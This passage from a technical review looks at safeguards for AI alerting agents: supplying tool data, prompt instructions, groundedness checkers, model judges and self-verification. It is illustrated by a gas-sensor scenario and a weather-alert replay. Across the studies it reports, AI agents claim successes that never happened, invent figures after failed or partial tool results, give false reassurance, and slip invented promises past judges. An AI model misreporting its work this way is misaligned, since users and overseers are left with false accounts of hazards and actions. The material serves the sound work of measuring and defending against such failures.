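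Another option is to resolve the conflict before the model sees it. In a case study from *Information Coordination as a Bridge* (2026), a model that received contradictory reports about the vehicle ahead gave hedged answers. A separate program then merged the reports into one record that noted the conflict and included a pedestrian the radar had missed. With this record, the model gave a consistent answer. However, an incorrectly merged record can mislead the model. In a pilot test, Zhang showed the models a single probability calculated from all four detectors. When three detectors were corrupted, the models followed the false majority on nearly every flow.

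Past readings may help to identify the faulty sensor. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes predicting the current scene from earlier ones and comparing each sensor with the prediction. The sensor that differs more from the prediction is more likely to be faulty. This suits a camera that suddenly produces nonsense, but it is risky for alarms. A sudden leak also departs from the expected pattern, so the method could treat the one sensor that detected it as faulty.

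### Tests of frontier models

The best evidence on recent frontier models comes from Kim's chemical-plant experiment. Seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, were given a classifier's diagnosis and were on average less accurate than the classifier alone. Choosing the correct source whenever either was correct would have given 92.8% accuracy, compared with the models' 77.4%, so the two sources together contained much more information than the models used.

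Kim's attempts to close the gap had little success. Reminding the models of their own earlier diagnosis stopped them from abandoning correct answers. But they then ignored 215 of the classifier's 295 useful corrections, up from 140, and accuracy fell to 72.2%. With more reasoning, four of the models became 5.2 points more accurate on their own but only 2.2 points more accurate with the classifier, and the smaller gain could not be distinguished from chance.

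Better evidence did help in one setting, the diagnosis of faults in rotating bearings. Kim added the vibration frequencies that each type of damage should produce. Among cases the models could diagnose with or without this information, the rate at which wrong advice overturned a correct diagnosis fell by about 25 percentage points when it was included. Regrouping the chemical-plant readings by subsystem, which added no new physical information, had no clear benefit.

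The other experiments provide less evidence about frontier models. Zhang's models had at most 14 billion parameters, and those in the wearable study had at most 35 billion. Guo and colleagues included GPT-5.5, but mainly to confirm that a better reliability estimate led to more corrections. None of these studies gave a frontier model two contradictory readings of the same quantity and then assessed the warning it wrote.

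## Supplying the data and instructing the model

Almost every alerting agent relies on two safeguards that are easy to add. Its developers give the model current data and instructions for using it. Both safeguards add text to the context without changing the model, so only tests can show how well they work.

### What data and instructions can guarantee

Developers often call supplying data to the model "grounding", though it does not by itself make the model's claims grounded. The two forms are tool access and retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and copies the closest matches into the context.

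In the boiler room, a program that always queries both sensors can guarantee that the context contains two readings, or an error message in place of each one that failed, but not that the alert agrees with them. *ToolFailBench* (2026) tests whether a model's answer agrees with what its tools returned. In some tasks, the tool returns a value that differs from the one the model has probably memorised, and the benchmark checks which of the two appears in the answer.

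Researchers have studied retrieval closely in medicine, where it reduces hallucination but does not eliminate it. The systematic review *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI* reports reductions of 30 to 50%. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a design for hospital bedsides that puts every number the model should mention into the prompt and instructs the model to introduce nothing else. Software then rejects any text containing a number it can't trace to the prompt. According to the paper, this "bounds fabrication but not misinterpretation".

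An instruction works by changing probabilities. The network gives each possible next token i a score zᵢ, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Every token keeps some probability because exp(z) is above zero for any finite score z. The instruction "Never report a status you did not receive" lowers the scores of some tokens but does not rule any out.

Suppose the model writes "Ventilation is running normally" after 25% of timeouts, or odds of 1 to 3. An instruction that divides those odds by 30 lowers them to 1 to 90, or about 1.1% of timeouts. With one timeout a day, staff would still read an invented status about once every three months. At a temperature of 0, the sentence might never appear for a given context, but a small change in the context could make it appear.

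### Benchmarks for staying within a document

The best-known tests of grounding give a model a document and check whether the document supports its answer. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes one of these, FACTS Grounding v2. Human raters chose documents from the web and wrote requests that call for long answers based on them, such as summaries and rewrites. Version 2 keeps the first version's prompts but updates the language models that judge the answers.

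The documents run to 32,000 tokens and cover medicine, law, finance, retail and technology, according to *Thomson* (2026). In scoring, a filter first disqualifies answers that fail to address the request, because a model could otherwise score well by writing almost nothing. Each judge then decides whether the whole answer is grounded, yes or no.

A high score shows that a model can stick to a good document, which an alerting agent needs to do. But the raters avoided requests that needed specialist knowledge or mathematical or logical reasoning, and each request came with material that could answer it. In the boiler room, by contrast, two readings disagree, a status is missing and a note may be misleading.

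### A replay of real weather alerts

Fadurudeen tested both safeguards on the weather assistant Stormwise. The study began in Tucson, Arizona, during a flash flood warning. The National Weather Service had issued two alerts, but a version of the assistant that received only the season and current conditions said that none were active.

The service's live feed contains only active alerts, so Fadurudeen had to record them as they appeared. A program checked 67 places every ten minutes between 19 and 23 October 2026. This produced 117 cases: 69 from American locations with an active alert, 32 from American locations with none, and 16 from foreign cities that the service doesn't cover. Fadurudeen then gave each saved case to five versions of the assistant, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6, so that every version received the same input.

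The versions differed in whether the model received the alerts and in the prompt. The production prompt is the one Stormwise ships with. The neutral prompt omits the production prompt's guidance on what to do when there are no alerts. It also omits the example phrase "no active alerts right now" from the output form, since a model might copy it. One version added an instruction to disclose that the assistant could not see live alerts and to point users to official sources. The last had no system prompt, only a question asking how to prepare in that location.

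| Version | Alerts supplied | False reassurance, alert cases | Any alarm, quiet cases | Alarm of "moderate" or higher, quiet cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production prompt | Yes | 0 of 66 | 0 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| Neutral prompt | Yes | 0 of 69 | 28 of 32 | 1 of 32 |
| Neutral prompt | No | 26 of 69 | 31 of 32 | 15 of 32 |
| Neutral prompt, told to disclose | No | 31 of 69 | 32 of 32 | 15 of 32 |
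| Question only | No | 0 of 69 | No level given | No level given |

Fadurudeen read all 342 replies to the alert cases without seeing which version had produced them, and counted a reply as false reassurance if it denied the alert or the hazard. All 57 such replies denied the hazard, either by describing conditions as calm or unremarkable or by stating that there was no immediate threat. The flat denial that had prompted the study did not recur.

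Supplying the alerts removed false reassurance under both prompts. With the neutral prompt, 26 cases improved and none got worse, which chance cannot plausibly explain. Finding no false reassurance in 66 cases is still compatible with a true rate of up to 5.5%.

The disclosure instruction had no such effect. Twelve of the 69 replies disclosed the blind spot, and 31 others gave false reassurance, five more than without the instruction. That increase could easily be due to chance. The count of 31 may be too low, because Fadurudeen classified any reply that both disclosed and reassured as a disclosure.

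When the user asked only how to prepare, the model always responded with a question about what they were preparing for, so the zero in the last row is not evidence of safety.

### False alarms on quiet days

The quiet cases show that supplying the data alone was not enough. With the neutral prompt and data showing no alerts, the assistant still assigned some level of danger in 28 of 32 cases. Nearly all of these ratings were "minor", and only one was "moderate" or higher. Whether the neutral prompt is acceptable therefore depends on how users respond to "minor". In the cases with alerts, the assistant matched the official severity 53% of the time with the neutral prompt and 87% with the production prompt.

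The versions that were not given alerts did badly at either threshold. They raised the alarm on quiet days and described conditions as calm during real warnings. Their only clues to whether an alert was active came from the current weather, which gave them little basis for judging. An instruction can make such a model more or less cautious, but it cannot supply the missing information.

Fadurudeen then tested one sentence of the production prompt, the instruction not to invent urgency when no alerts are active. Adding it to the neutral prompt reduced false alarms from 28 of 32 to 10. Removing it from the production prompt raised them only from zero to one, so a developer who tested the sentence only by deleting it would have concluded that it was useless. Some other part of the production prompt or form has the same effect, but Fadurudeen did not identify which.

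### Errors that no instruction would have fixed

The weather service sometimes broadcasts test messages, and an early version of the dataset contained ten "tsunami" cases that were all tests. Fadurudeen noticed only because the model identified one of them as a test in its reply. Each message has a status field, and a line of code can discard anything not marked "Actual". Stormwise did not check this field, so it could have presented a test to a user as a real tsunami warning.

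The assistant also lost four of its 585 replies because they came back without required fields. All four used the production prompt, and three were alert cases. The failed cases succeeded when Fadurudeen reran them, but they used 439 to 488 of the 500 tokens allowed, so ordinary variation had probably pushed the original replies over the limit. Complicated alerts need longer replies, so a tight limit tends to cause failures when there is most to warn about. The users in the three alert cases would have missed their alerts, even though the table counts no false reassurance.

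The third error was in the measurement. Fadurudeen first used a program that searched replies for reassuring phrases. It flagged 21 replies, but only 4 of them gave false reassurance, and it missed the other 53 cases. By its count, the disclosure instruction cut false reassurance from 21.7% to 5.8%. In a 16-case pilot, the measured rate with the instruction was zero. A developer who relied on either result would have shipped an instruction that had no measurable effect.

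The hand labels also have weaknesses. Fadurudeen built Stormwise and was the only rater. A first pass with yes-or-no labels classed 6 of the 66 production replies as false reassurance. After rereading them, Fadurudeen judged that none denied the alert or hazard, wrote a seven-category scheme, and relabelled all the replies, which brought the figure to zero. Under the final labels, 3 production replies still downplayed the alert and 4 addressed a different hazard. A reply that downplays an alert may warn too weakly, so 0 of 66 does not mean that every production reply gave an adequate warning.

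The sample limits the result further. The 69 alert cases come from 59 independent events, none of them rated "extreme", and the late-October sample includes almost no tornadoes, tropical storms, heatwaves or fire weather. The recording computer was asleep for 77% of the period, so short-lived warnings are probably underrepresented. The study used a single model and gave it only the alerts' headline fields, not the full official text.

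### Reporting a failure the model can see

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) got a much better result from instructions in *Failure-Transparent Agents*. They wrote 100 tasks in which a tool had already failed, and gave six models the user's request and the record of the failure. The five kinds of failure were a page that would not load, a missing attachment, a crashed program, a refused permission and out-of-date data. They specified in advance what evidence a truthful claim of success would need. If a test program had crashed, for example, a model could report the crash and suggest a next step, but could not claim that the tests had passed.

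Each model answered every task twice under each of three policies, for a total of 3,600 replies. The baseline instruction was to give an accurate and helpful reply. The transparency instruction added a ban on unsupported claims to have seen, checked or completed anything, and a request to disclose the limitation and suggest a next step. The evidence contract required four fields: status, evidence, limitation and next action. In the boiler room example, the evidence field would hold the two sensor readings and the limitation field would hold the failed ventilation query.

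The table shows false success, the share of replies that claimed an unavailable action or task had succeeded.

| Model | Baseline | Transparency instruction | Evidence contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.0% | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 15.5% | 6.5% | 0.5% |
| Ministral 8B 3.0 | 29.5% | 19.5% | 0.0% |
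| Nemotron Super 3 | 26.5% | 20.5% | 2.0% |
| All six | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |

Annotators judged 98.8% of replies under the contract useful, up from 74.9% at baseline, so the improvement did not come from making the models refuse. The contract also worked more evenly across models than the transparency instruction, which worked well on Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra but left Nemotron and Ministral claiming false success in about a fifth of their replies. Even under the contract, about 10 of 1,200 replies claimed a success that never happened.

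Most of the baseline errors came in tasks where the user pressured the model. In a fifth of the tasks, the user demanded a choice between fixed answers, and in another fifth the user asked the model to hide the failure. For the three models that Zhu and colleagues tested first, false success reached 85% under forced choice but was already near zero when the request was neutral, urgent or hinted at an expected answer. Their overall rate was 28.5% and the five groups were the same size, so the rate when the user asked the model to hide the failure can have been at most 57.5%. The groups contained different tasks, so the wording of the requests may not explain the whole difference.

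An alerting agent's output form can also force a choice, for example when a ventilation field accepts only "running" or "stopped". The evidence contract may have worked largely because it gives the agent a place to report that the query failed. Zhu and colleagues can't confirm this, because the contract changed the wording, rules and layout at once.

The study's choice of tasks limits what it shows about alerts. None of the tasks contained contradictory evidence, such as two sensors that disagree, and the tool had failed in every task, so a model that always reported failure would have had a perfect score for honesty. Without the quiet cases in Stormwise, Fadurudeen would have found the neutral prompt as good as the production prompt, which shows why such a test should include working tools. Zhu and colleagues also report no check of the labels by a second annotator.

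### When the input contains a false detail

Clinical researchers have tested instructions against a different problem, a falsehood planted in the context. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, wrote 300 short patient cases, each with one invented laboratory test, physical sign or disease. They counted a hallucination whenever a model elaborated on the invented detail. The rate averaged 66% across six models, and a prompt designed to reduce hallucination lowered it to 44%. Setting the temperature to 0 made no significant difference, which makes sense if elaborating on the detail was already the model's most likely response.

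The prompt helped GPT-4o most, cutting its rate from 53% to 23%. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) later reported rates for GPT-5 of 65% without the prompt and 7.67% with it. A newer model can therefore be worse by default and better when instructed, so a developer who changes models has to test the prompt again.

An answer that repeated the invented detail would be grounded in the case notes but medically false. The closest parallel in the boiler room is the stored note about sensor A, which the model might accept and build on. A prompt that encourages doubt could also lead a model to doubt a true entry, and the hallucination rate would not include such errors.

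### Why disclosure helped in one study and not in the other

The disclosure instruction failed even though Zhu and colleagues' transparency instruction had more than halved false success, and Fadurudeen could not explain the difference. One plausible explanation is that a model can report a failure it sees but cannot notice data that never arrived. Zhu and colleagues put the failure in the context, whereas the blind weather assistant received no alerts.

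In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) provide a way to test this within one study. They ran four agents on 30 tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server, and injected nine kinds of fault. They then repeated the runs with a clause telling the agents to report unavailable data and never to make up a value that no tool had returned.

The clause reduced fabrication after explicit errors, for example from 15% to 6% when the system denied permission. It did not help when a tool returned plausible but incomplete data, and fabrication in those cases went from 38% to 40%. In one such run, an agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported their sum, $32,000, as the total revenue. The true total was $48,750, but nothing indicated to the agent that its answer was made up. Kraishan found a similar gap between how often agents react to errors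 and how often they react to wrong values.

Kaynar and colleagues also kept the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs with misleading partial data, 19.8% with an empty result and 16.0% with a message that the data were unavailable. This supports the explanation, though Llama-3.1-8B fabricated answers almost as often with the message (33%) as with partial data (37%).

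Instructing a model to report whether retrieval succeeded can reduce dishonest replies even when the tool does not mark a failure as an error. Sethi and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash unusable results in eight forms, two marked as errors and six marked as successful. The model was never dishonest about the marked errors, but 45.3% of its replies were dishonest when the tool returned "[REDACTED]" with a success code. The researchers then added an instruction to begin every answer with a line giving the retrieval status as "OK" or "FAILED", and listed what counts as a failure. Dishonest replies fell from 14.1% to 0.9% overall.

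Two instructions to check the result, neither of which named a failure state, left dishonesty at 4.5% and 6.5%. Letting the model declare failure therefore seems to matter as much as asking it to be careful. The status line worked less well in the prompt from CrewAI, an agent framework, where it reduced dishonesty from 28.3% to 6.1%.

A model can detect a redaction mark once an instruction draws attention to it, but half a sales table looks like a complete one. Instructions can therefore help when a success code is wrong, provided that the result itself has a visible defect. Sethi and colleagues supplied only unusable results, so they, like Zhu and colleagues, did not measure how often the instruction would make a model reject good data.

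| Study and instruction | Problem in the input | Error rate without it | Error rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, transparency | Visible tool failure | 22.8% | 9.3% |
| Zhu and colleagues, evidence contract | Visible tool failure | 22.8% | 0.8% |
| Kaynar and colleagues, honesty clause | Permission denied | 15% | 6% |
| Kaynar and colleagues, honesty clause | Plausible partial data | 38% | 40% |
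| Sethi and colleagues, status line | Unusable result, usually marked as success | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| Fadurudeen, disclosure | Alerts never supplied | 37.7% | 44.9% |
| Omar and colleagues, six models | Invented clinical detail | 66% | 44% |
| Omar and colleagues, GPT-5 | Invented clinical detail | 65% | 8% |

These rates count different errors by different models, so only changes within a row are meaningful. The pattern mostly fits the explanation, but the weather result fits less well than it first seems to, because the disclosure instruction stated that the model could not see live alerts, and the model still mentioned this in only 12 of 69 replies.

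Other differences between the studies may have contributed. In their transparency instruction, Zhu and colleagues prohibited unsupported claims, whereas Fadurudeen asked for a disclosure and did not forbid a calm description alongside it. Stormwise's form required a main concern and a severity but had no field for what the assistant had not checked. Rerunning the blind cases with a status line, or with a tool result reporting that the alert query had failed, would help separate these possibilities.

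### Putting the warning in the tool result

The location of a warning about missing evidence can matter more than its content. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) removed the passages that answered each question from a search index. An ordinary search tool still returns its closest matches when the answer is missing, and 65% of the agents' wrong answers copied a phrase from one of those irrelevant passages. The researchers tried two remedies: a system prompt instruction telling the agent to answer "unknown" when it had no supporting evidence, and a message from the tool that it had found no reliable results.

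For Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5, the system prompt raised the average share of "unknown" answers from 24.4% to 32.3%. The tool's message raised it to 83.7% and cut wrong answers from 64.5% to 10.5%. When the message also suggested trying another query or answering "unknown", the share of "unknown" answers rose to 92.5%. With a low-confidence warning above the usual passages, it was only 29.2%.

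Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 behaved differently. They usually answered from memory, and said "unknown" 17.3% of the time with the system prompt and only 3.2% with the tool's message. With the message, their answers from memory were correct on 39% of the questions. No model has this morning's gas level in memory, so the result may not apply to sensors, but it shows that a more capable model may still answer after an empty search.

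The tool in this experiment had advance information on which questions had no answer. Real search software has to estimate this, and the detectors that Chandradevan and colleagues tried missed many cases. An alert feed is easier to handle because the calling code can usually distinguish a timeout from a reply.

### "No alert found" and "alerts not checked"

An empty list of alerts may mean that no alert is active, that the query failed, or that the service doesn't cover the location. The model can't tell which unless the context includes that information. Stormwise handles the last case for cities outside the United States by marking the location as unsupported instead of passing on an empty list.

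A query can also run without errors and still search for the wrong thing. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied commercial data services that describe the terms they accept in prose, or only by example. In one people-search service, the job level "vp" returned 28,417 records and "vice_president" returned none, but both queries returned the same success code.

When twelve models used services like this for ordinary requests, 94 of their runs ended with an empty result. In 41% of these, the model wrongly told the user that nothing matched, and in 12% it invented a figure. Eleven runs tried another term first, but none found the right one. In a separate test, listing every accepted term in the tool's schema reduced failures from 88 in 88 attempts to none in 89. Li and colleagues also recommend repeating an empty query without the filter to check whether the service returns anything.

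Empty results mislead models in simpler settings too. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026), agents with a neutral prompt reported "no data", without mentioning a technical problem, in 56.6% of the cases where a broken tool returned an empty payload. Adding safety language to the prompt increased how often agents blamed a nonexistent policy, from 0.25% of cases to 3.95%.

The two messages call for different levels of concern. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a warning is active, and the feed wrongly returns an empty list in 10% of the cases where one is. After an empty list, the probability of an active warning is

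(0.05 × 0.10) / (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 0.5%.

If nobody has checked the feed, or if a misspelled place name makes every query return an empty list, the figure is still 5%, ten times as high. A reply of "no active alerts" would sound equally reassuring in all three situations.

The remedy is to have ordinary code record in the context which service each query called, for what place, at what time, and whether the call succeeded. The agent can then report either that the service listed no active alerts for Tucson at 14:05, or that it could not check. The code can guarantee that this record is present for every failure it detects, but not that the model will repeat it accurately. A feed broken at its source would still produce an entry that reads "checked, no active alerts".

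## Verification modules

Good data and clear instructions still leave some alerts with unsupported claims. A verification module checks each draft before anyone receives it. Suppose the agent in the boiler room writes this one:

"Level: none. Sensor A reads 95 ppm. Sensor B reads 4 ppm and confirms there is no danger. Ventilation is running normally."

Sensor A's current reading is 180 ppm, and the 95 comes from last week's note. Sensor B is stuck at 4 ppm, and the ventilation query timed out. What a check can find in this draft depends on what it consults:

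| Check | What it consults | What it can catch | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | The tool log: values, units, times, sensor names | 95 ppm, since the latest value is 180; a ventilation status with no tool result behind it | "Confirms there is no danger"; B's 4 ppm |
| Groundedness classifier | One claim and the context | "Ventilation is running normally" | 95 ppm, if it overlooks the date; B's 4 ppm |
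| Second model as judge | Whatever text the site sends it | Any unsupported claim, and "none" at 180 ppm | Mistakes it shares with the writer; B's 4 ppm |
| Same model reviewing itself | The same context | Slips | Its own misreadings; B's 4 ppm |
| Repeated samples | Other drafts from the same context | Claims that vary between drafts | Claims that every draft repeats, including B's 4 ppm |
| Fresh reading | The sensor, or another instrument | An old value or a brief fault | A stuck sensor, unless the reading comes from another instrument |

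If sensor B is broken and the agent accurately repeats its reading of 4 ppm, comparing the agent's statement with its context will not expose the error. Such a comparison would also miss the false tool results that agents repeated in the experiments by Yang and colleagues. Zhang's conflict-aware check for intrusion detectors avoided this problem by using the raw traffic.

### What a check removes and what a veto costs

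If 10% of drafts are ungrounded and the verifier catches 80% of them, 2% of all drafts still go out with an unsupported claim. A verifier that shares many of the mistakes of the model that wrote the draft might catch only 40%, which leaves 6%. The 10% starting figure is realistic, as *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites hallucination rates of 6.5 to 19.2% for the newest models from four leading developers when they summarised a supplied document.

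A verifier can also block a good alert. Suppose the agent already misses 5% of hazards and the verifier wrongly blocks 5% of the true alerts. The miss rate becomes

5% + 95% × 5% = 9.75%,

almost double. In question answering, a wrongly blocked answer usually turns into "I don't know", and the user can look elsewhere. In alerting it turns into silence, which gives staff no reason to look.

In the earlier boiler-room example, the sensor gave 98 true alarms and 999 false ones over 100,000 checks. A veto that blocks 5% of true alarms would miss about 4.9 leaks. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, those misses are as harmful as 4,900 false alarms, so the veto would do more harm than good even if it stopped all 999 false alarms. A veto that did stop all 999 would break even if it blocked about 1% of true alarms.

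A veto on all-clears is much less risky, because if it wrongly blocks a "none", someone only has to look at the readings. At a 5% error rate and one check an hour, that would happen about once every 20 hours.

A verifier that withholds a whole message because of one unsupported sentence, such as "There is a leak", can block a justified evacuation. A safer verifier replaces that sentence with the raw readings and leaves the alert level unchanged.

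Deleting statements can remove correct ones too. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can increase its proportion of supported statements by dropping the difficult ones, so a fair test has to count the correct statements that an intervention removes.

### How accurate groundedness checkers are

A groundedness checker classifies a claim as supported or unsupported by the given evidence. The usual public test is LLM-AggreFact, which combines 11 human-labeled datasets. Its metric is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects, so random guessing scores 50%.

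Hobbs and Hinson, who sell the system they tested, ran it once on all 29,320 test claims. The system asks up to three models from different providers about each part of a claim, and counts a contradiction only if two of them agree. The table compares the system with two of those models used alone.

| Checker | Supported claims kept | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
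| Model A alone | 89.1% | 66.6% | 77.9% |
| Model B alone | 88.4% | 66.3% | 77.3% |
| Full system | 81.9% | 77.2% | 79.5% |

The full system matches the best published score, 79.45%. The top five published systems score within about one point of each other, so which one is used matters less than how it balances the two kinds of error.

If 10% of an agent's claims are unsupported, model A would remove unsupported claims amounting to 6.7% of all claims and let through the other 3.3%. It would also reject 10.9% of the supported claims, so about 60% of its rejections would be wrong.

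The checker's errors add up over a whole message. If an alert contains three supported claims and the checker keeps each independently with a probability of 89.1%, it keeps all three 71% of the time. If rejecting any one claim blocked the alert, a 5% miss rate would rise to about 33%. The real miss rate would probably be lower, since a claim like "Sensor A reads 180 ppm" is easier to check than many benchmark claims and errors within one alert may coincide. But even a small fraction of that increase would exceed the 1% break-even.

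Checking one sentence at a time helps to find a single wrong detail in an otherwise accurate text. On news summaries of that kind, model A caught 21 of 57 unsupported claims and the full system caught 33, partly because it checked each sentence separately. However, this method can miss a misleading overall impression. For example, it might have passed the false reassurance in Fadurudeen's weather replay, since "conditions are calm" may well agree with the current weather data.

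A checker may also accept a plausible claim that its source does not support. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) tested whether models could tell if a court decision supported a claim about it. The models often accepted claims that were correct as general law but unsupported by the decision. A checker in the boiler room could likewise accept "The fan prevents gas from building up" based on general knowledge about fans. *GSAR* (2026) criticises several widely used groundedness measures for giving a claim that rests on a tool's value the same weight as one that rests on background knowledge.

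Any checker looks worse when errors are rare. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trained a small classifier on the internal activity of a model as it processed other models' answers. The classifier's AUROC, the chance that it gives a random bad output a higher risk score than a random good one, was 0.88 to 0.89; guessing would score 0.5. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that are right, was 0.76 overall but 0.40 for two models that hallucinated in only about 10% of answers.

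A checker's score also depends on whether the benchmark's annotators marked characters, words, names or sentences. In *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), one prediction's score ranges from 0.27 to 1.00 depending on that choice. A site therefore needs to test a checker on its own alerts.

### Model judges

A general-purpose model can check whether an agent followed procedure, as well as checking single claims. Mohammadi (2026) tested this in *trajectory-judge*, using a simulated customer-support desk where a script always acted correctly. A program then introduced one fault into some of the runs, such as a refund issued without the eligibility check. This produced 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, all with exact labels.

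One judge, a 14-billion-parameter model, saw only the customer's request and the final reply. In four categories where the fault did not change the reply, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults. It flagged the clean versions of the same runs just as often, so it was not detecting the faults.

When the same model saw every step and had instructions to check each one, it flagged all 200 of those faults and none of the 100 clean runs. But the judge missed 41 of the 50 runs in which the final reply ended with an invented promise, such as "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order". These runs used four invented sentences. The judge caught one of them all 8 times it appeared, and the other three only once in 42 runs. An alert is a final reply, so a judge's approval of the agent's procedure may be no evidence that the message is accurate.

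Running the judge three times and taking a majority vote gave no measurable gain, because most of its misses recurred in every run. A smaller, 8-billion-parameter judge flagged 397 of the 400 runs. These rates come from two older models in one simulated setting and may not apply elsewhere. The larger judge raised no false flags, but it was tested on only 100 clean runs, so the result is compatible with a true false-flag rate of 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of runs were faulty, only 55% of its flags would be correct.

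Newer judges also have limits. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports 84% balanced accuracy for its best judge, which tended to flag too few hallucinations. Combining it with other judges did not help.

Judges also wrongly reject grounded output when they receive incomplete evidence. In *EVIDENT* (2026), a judge agreed with people on about 90% of runs by agents that operate a screen. In one disagreement, an early processing step left out visual details from a screenshot, and the later steps classified a grounded answer as ungrounded. Similarly, if the site's code in the boiler room example sent the verifier only sensor B's reading, "Sensor A reads 180 ppm" would look invented.

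### When the checker shares the writer's mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistake. On one leaderboard with 71 models and four-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The overlap was larger for more accurate models, even those from different companies. Models used as judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models because they accepted errors that they shared with those models.

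Adding judges does little to make up for this overlap. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models judged whether one sentence follows from another, a task close to a groundedness check. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never all be wrong together. On one dataset, the panel scored 77.7%, while the best single judge scored 84.2%. Changing the type of model may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with models built to return a decision instead of text, and found that both types made mistakes on the same cases.

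Other measurements are more encouraging. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examined questions on which Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer every time, and found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on 9.6% of them.

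Part of the conflict arises because the 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong. Suppose a writer makes 100 errors, the checker would get 30 of the same questions wrong, and the wrong answers match in 60% of those 30 cases. The checker then accepts 18 of the 100 errors and can catch the other 82. The relevant measure for a safety check is the share of the writer's errors that the checker accepts, which a site can measure directly using drafts that contain known errors.

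The most systematic comparison is by Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, who tested 37 models on nine benchmarks. They measured how much more accurate the answers were after the verifier had filtered them:

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct.

Models gained most from checking answers from a different model family and least from checking their own. The gain was smaller when the two models' answers were more similar. Checking helped most on mathematics and logic tasks, so the gain may be smaller for the wording of an alert.

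### A model reviewing its own draft

In Chain-of-Verification, a 2023 method, a model writes a draft, plans questions that would test it, answers each question independently and then revises the draft. In the boiler room, one question might be "What did the ventilation query return?" Checking the tool log would show that the status was missing, but a model that answered from its general knowledge could repeat the error. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes the risk of confirming wrong answers without outside data as the method's main weakness.

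According to *Cross-Context Review* (2026), Huang and colleagues found in 2024 that models could not correct their own reasoning without external feedback, and that trying sometimes made the answers worse.

Whether a model corrects an error depends partly on whose text contains it. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) placed the same error in a model's own output and in a user's message, and found that models often corrected only the user's. This "blind spot" averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training, and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Forcing the model to continue with a word that signals a correction reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so the models could often recognise the error but did not check for it unprompted. *Cross-Context Review* proposes moving the review to a new session, where the model receives the draft as someone else's text.

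A separate review may help reasoning models less, because many already check their own work. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1 to 2% of outputs from two older model families. The errors that remain may also be harder to fix. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a study by Li in which stronger models corrected a smaller share of their own errors than weaker ones.

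Training can improve self-checking. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) trained models on examples of verification, which reduced wrong answers with little loss of correct ones. Rival methods reduced wrong answers mainly by making the model abstain. The paper covered facts a model might have learned, not current conditions such as the state of a fan.

### Agreement across repeated samples

SelfCheckGPT, from 2023, looks for disagreement between a model's repeated answers, as Kalai and colleagues later did with pairs. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues published in 2024, first groups the answers by meaning, so that two wordings of one answer do not count as a disagreement. If p is the share of answers in each group, the entropy is

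H = −Σ p log p.

If five of ten drafts list the ventilation as running and five list its status as unknown, the entropy H is 0.69. If all ten list it as running, H is zero and the claim looks certain.

Tan and colleagues tested this weakness on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. When a model's wrong answers varied, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. When the model repeated the same wrong answer in all 15 samples, AUROC fell to between 0.36 and 0.54, about as good as guessing or worse. Larger models made fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones, so semantic entropy may miss a growing share of errors as models improve.

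Repeated errors are common in some settings. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that about 12% of one model's hallucinations were identical across ten runs. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), over 68% of one class of confident errors persisted across ten samples.

An invented claim can also make the next one look more certain. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found that semantic entropy was 28 to 34% lower for inventions that directly followed another invention than for the first in the run. An agent that has invented the claim "The fan is on" may therefore add "so gas cannot build up" with little sign of uncertainty.

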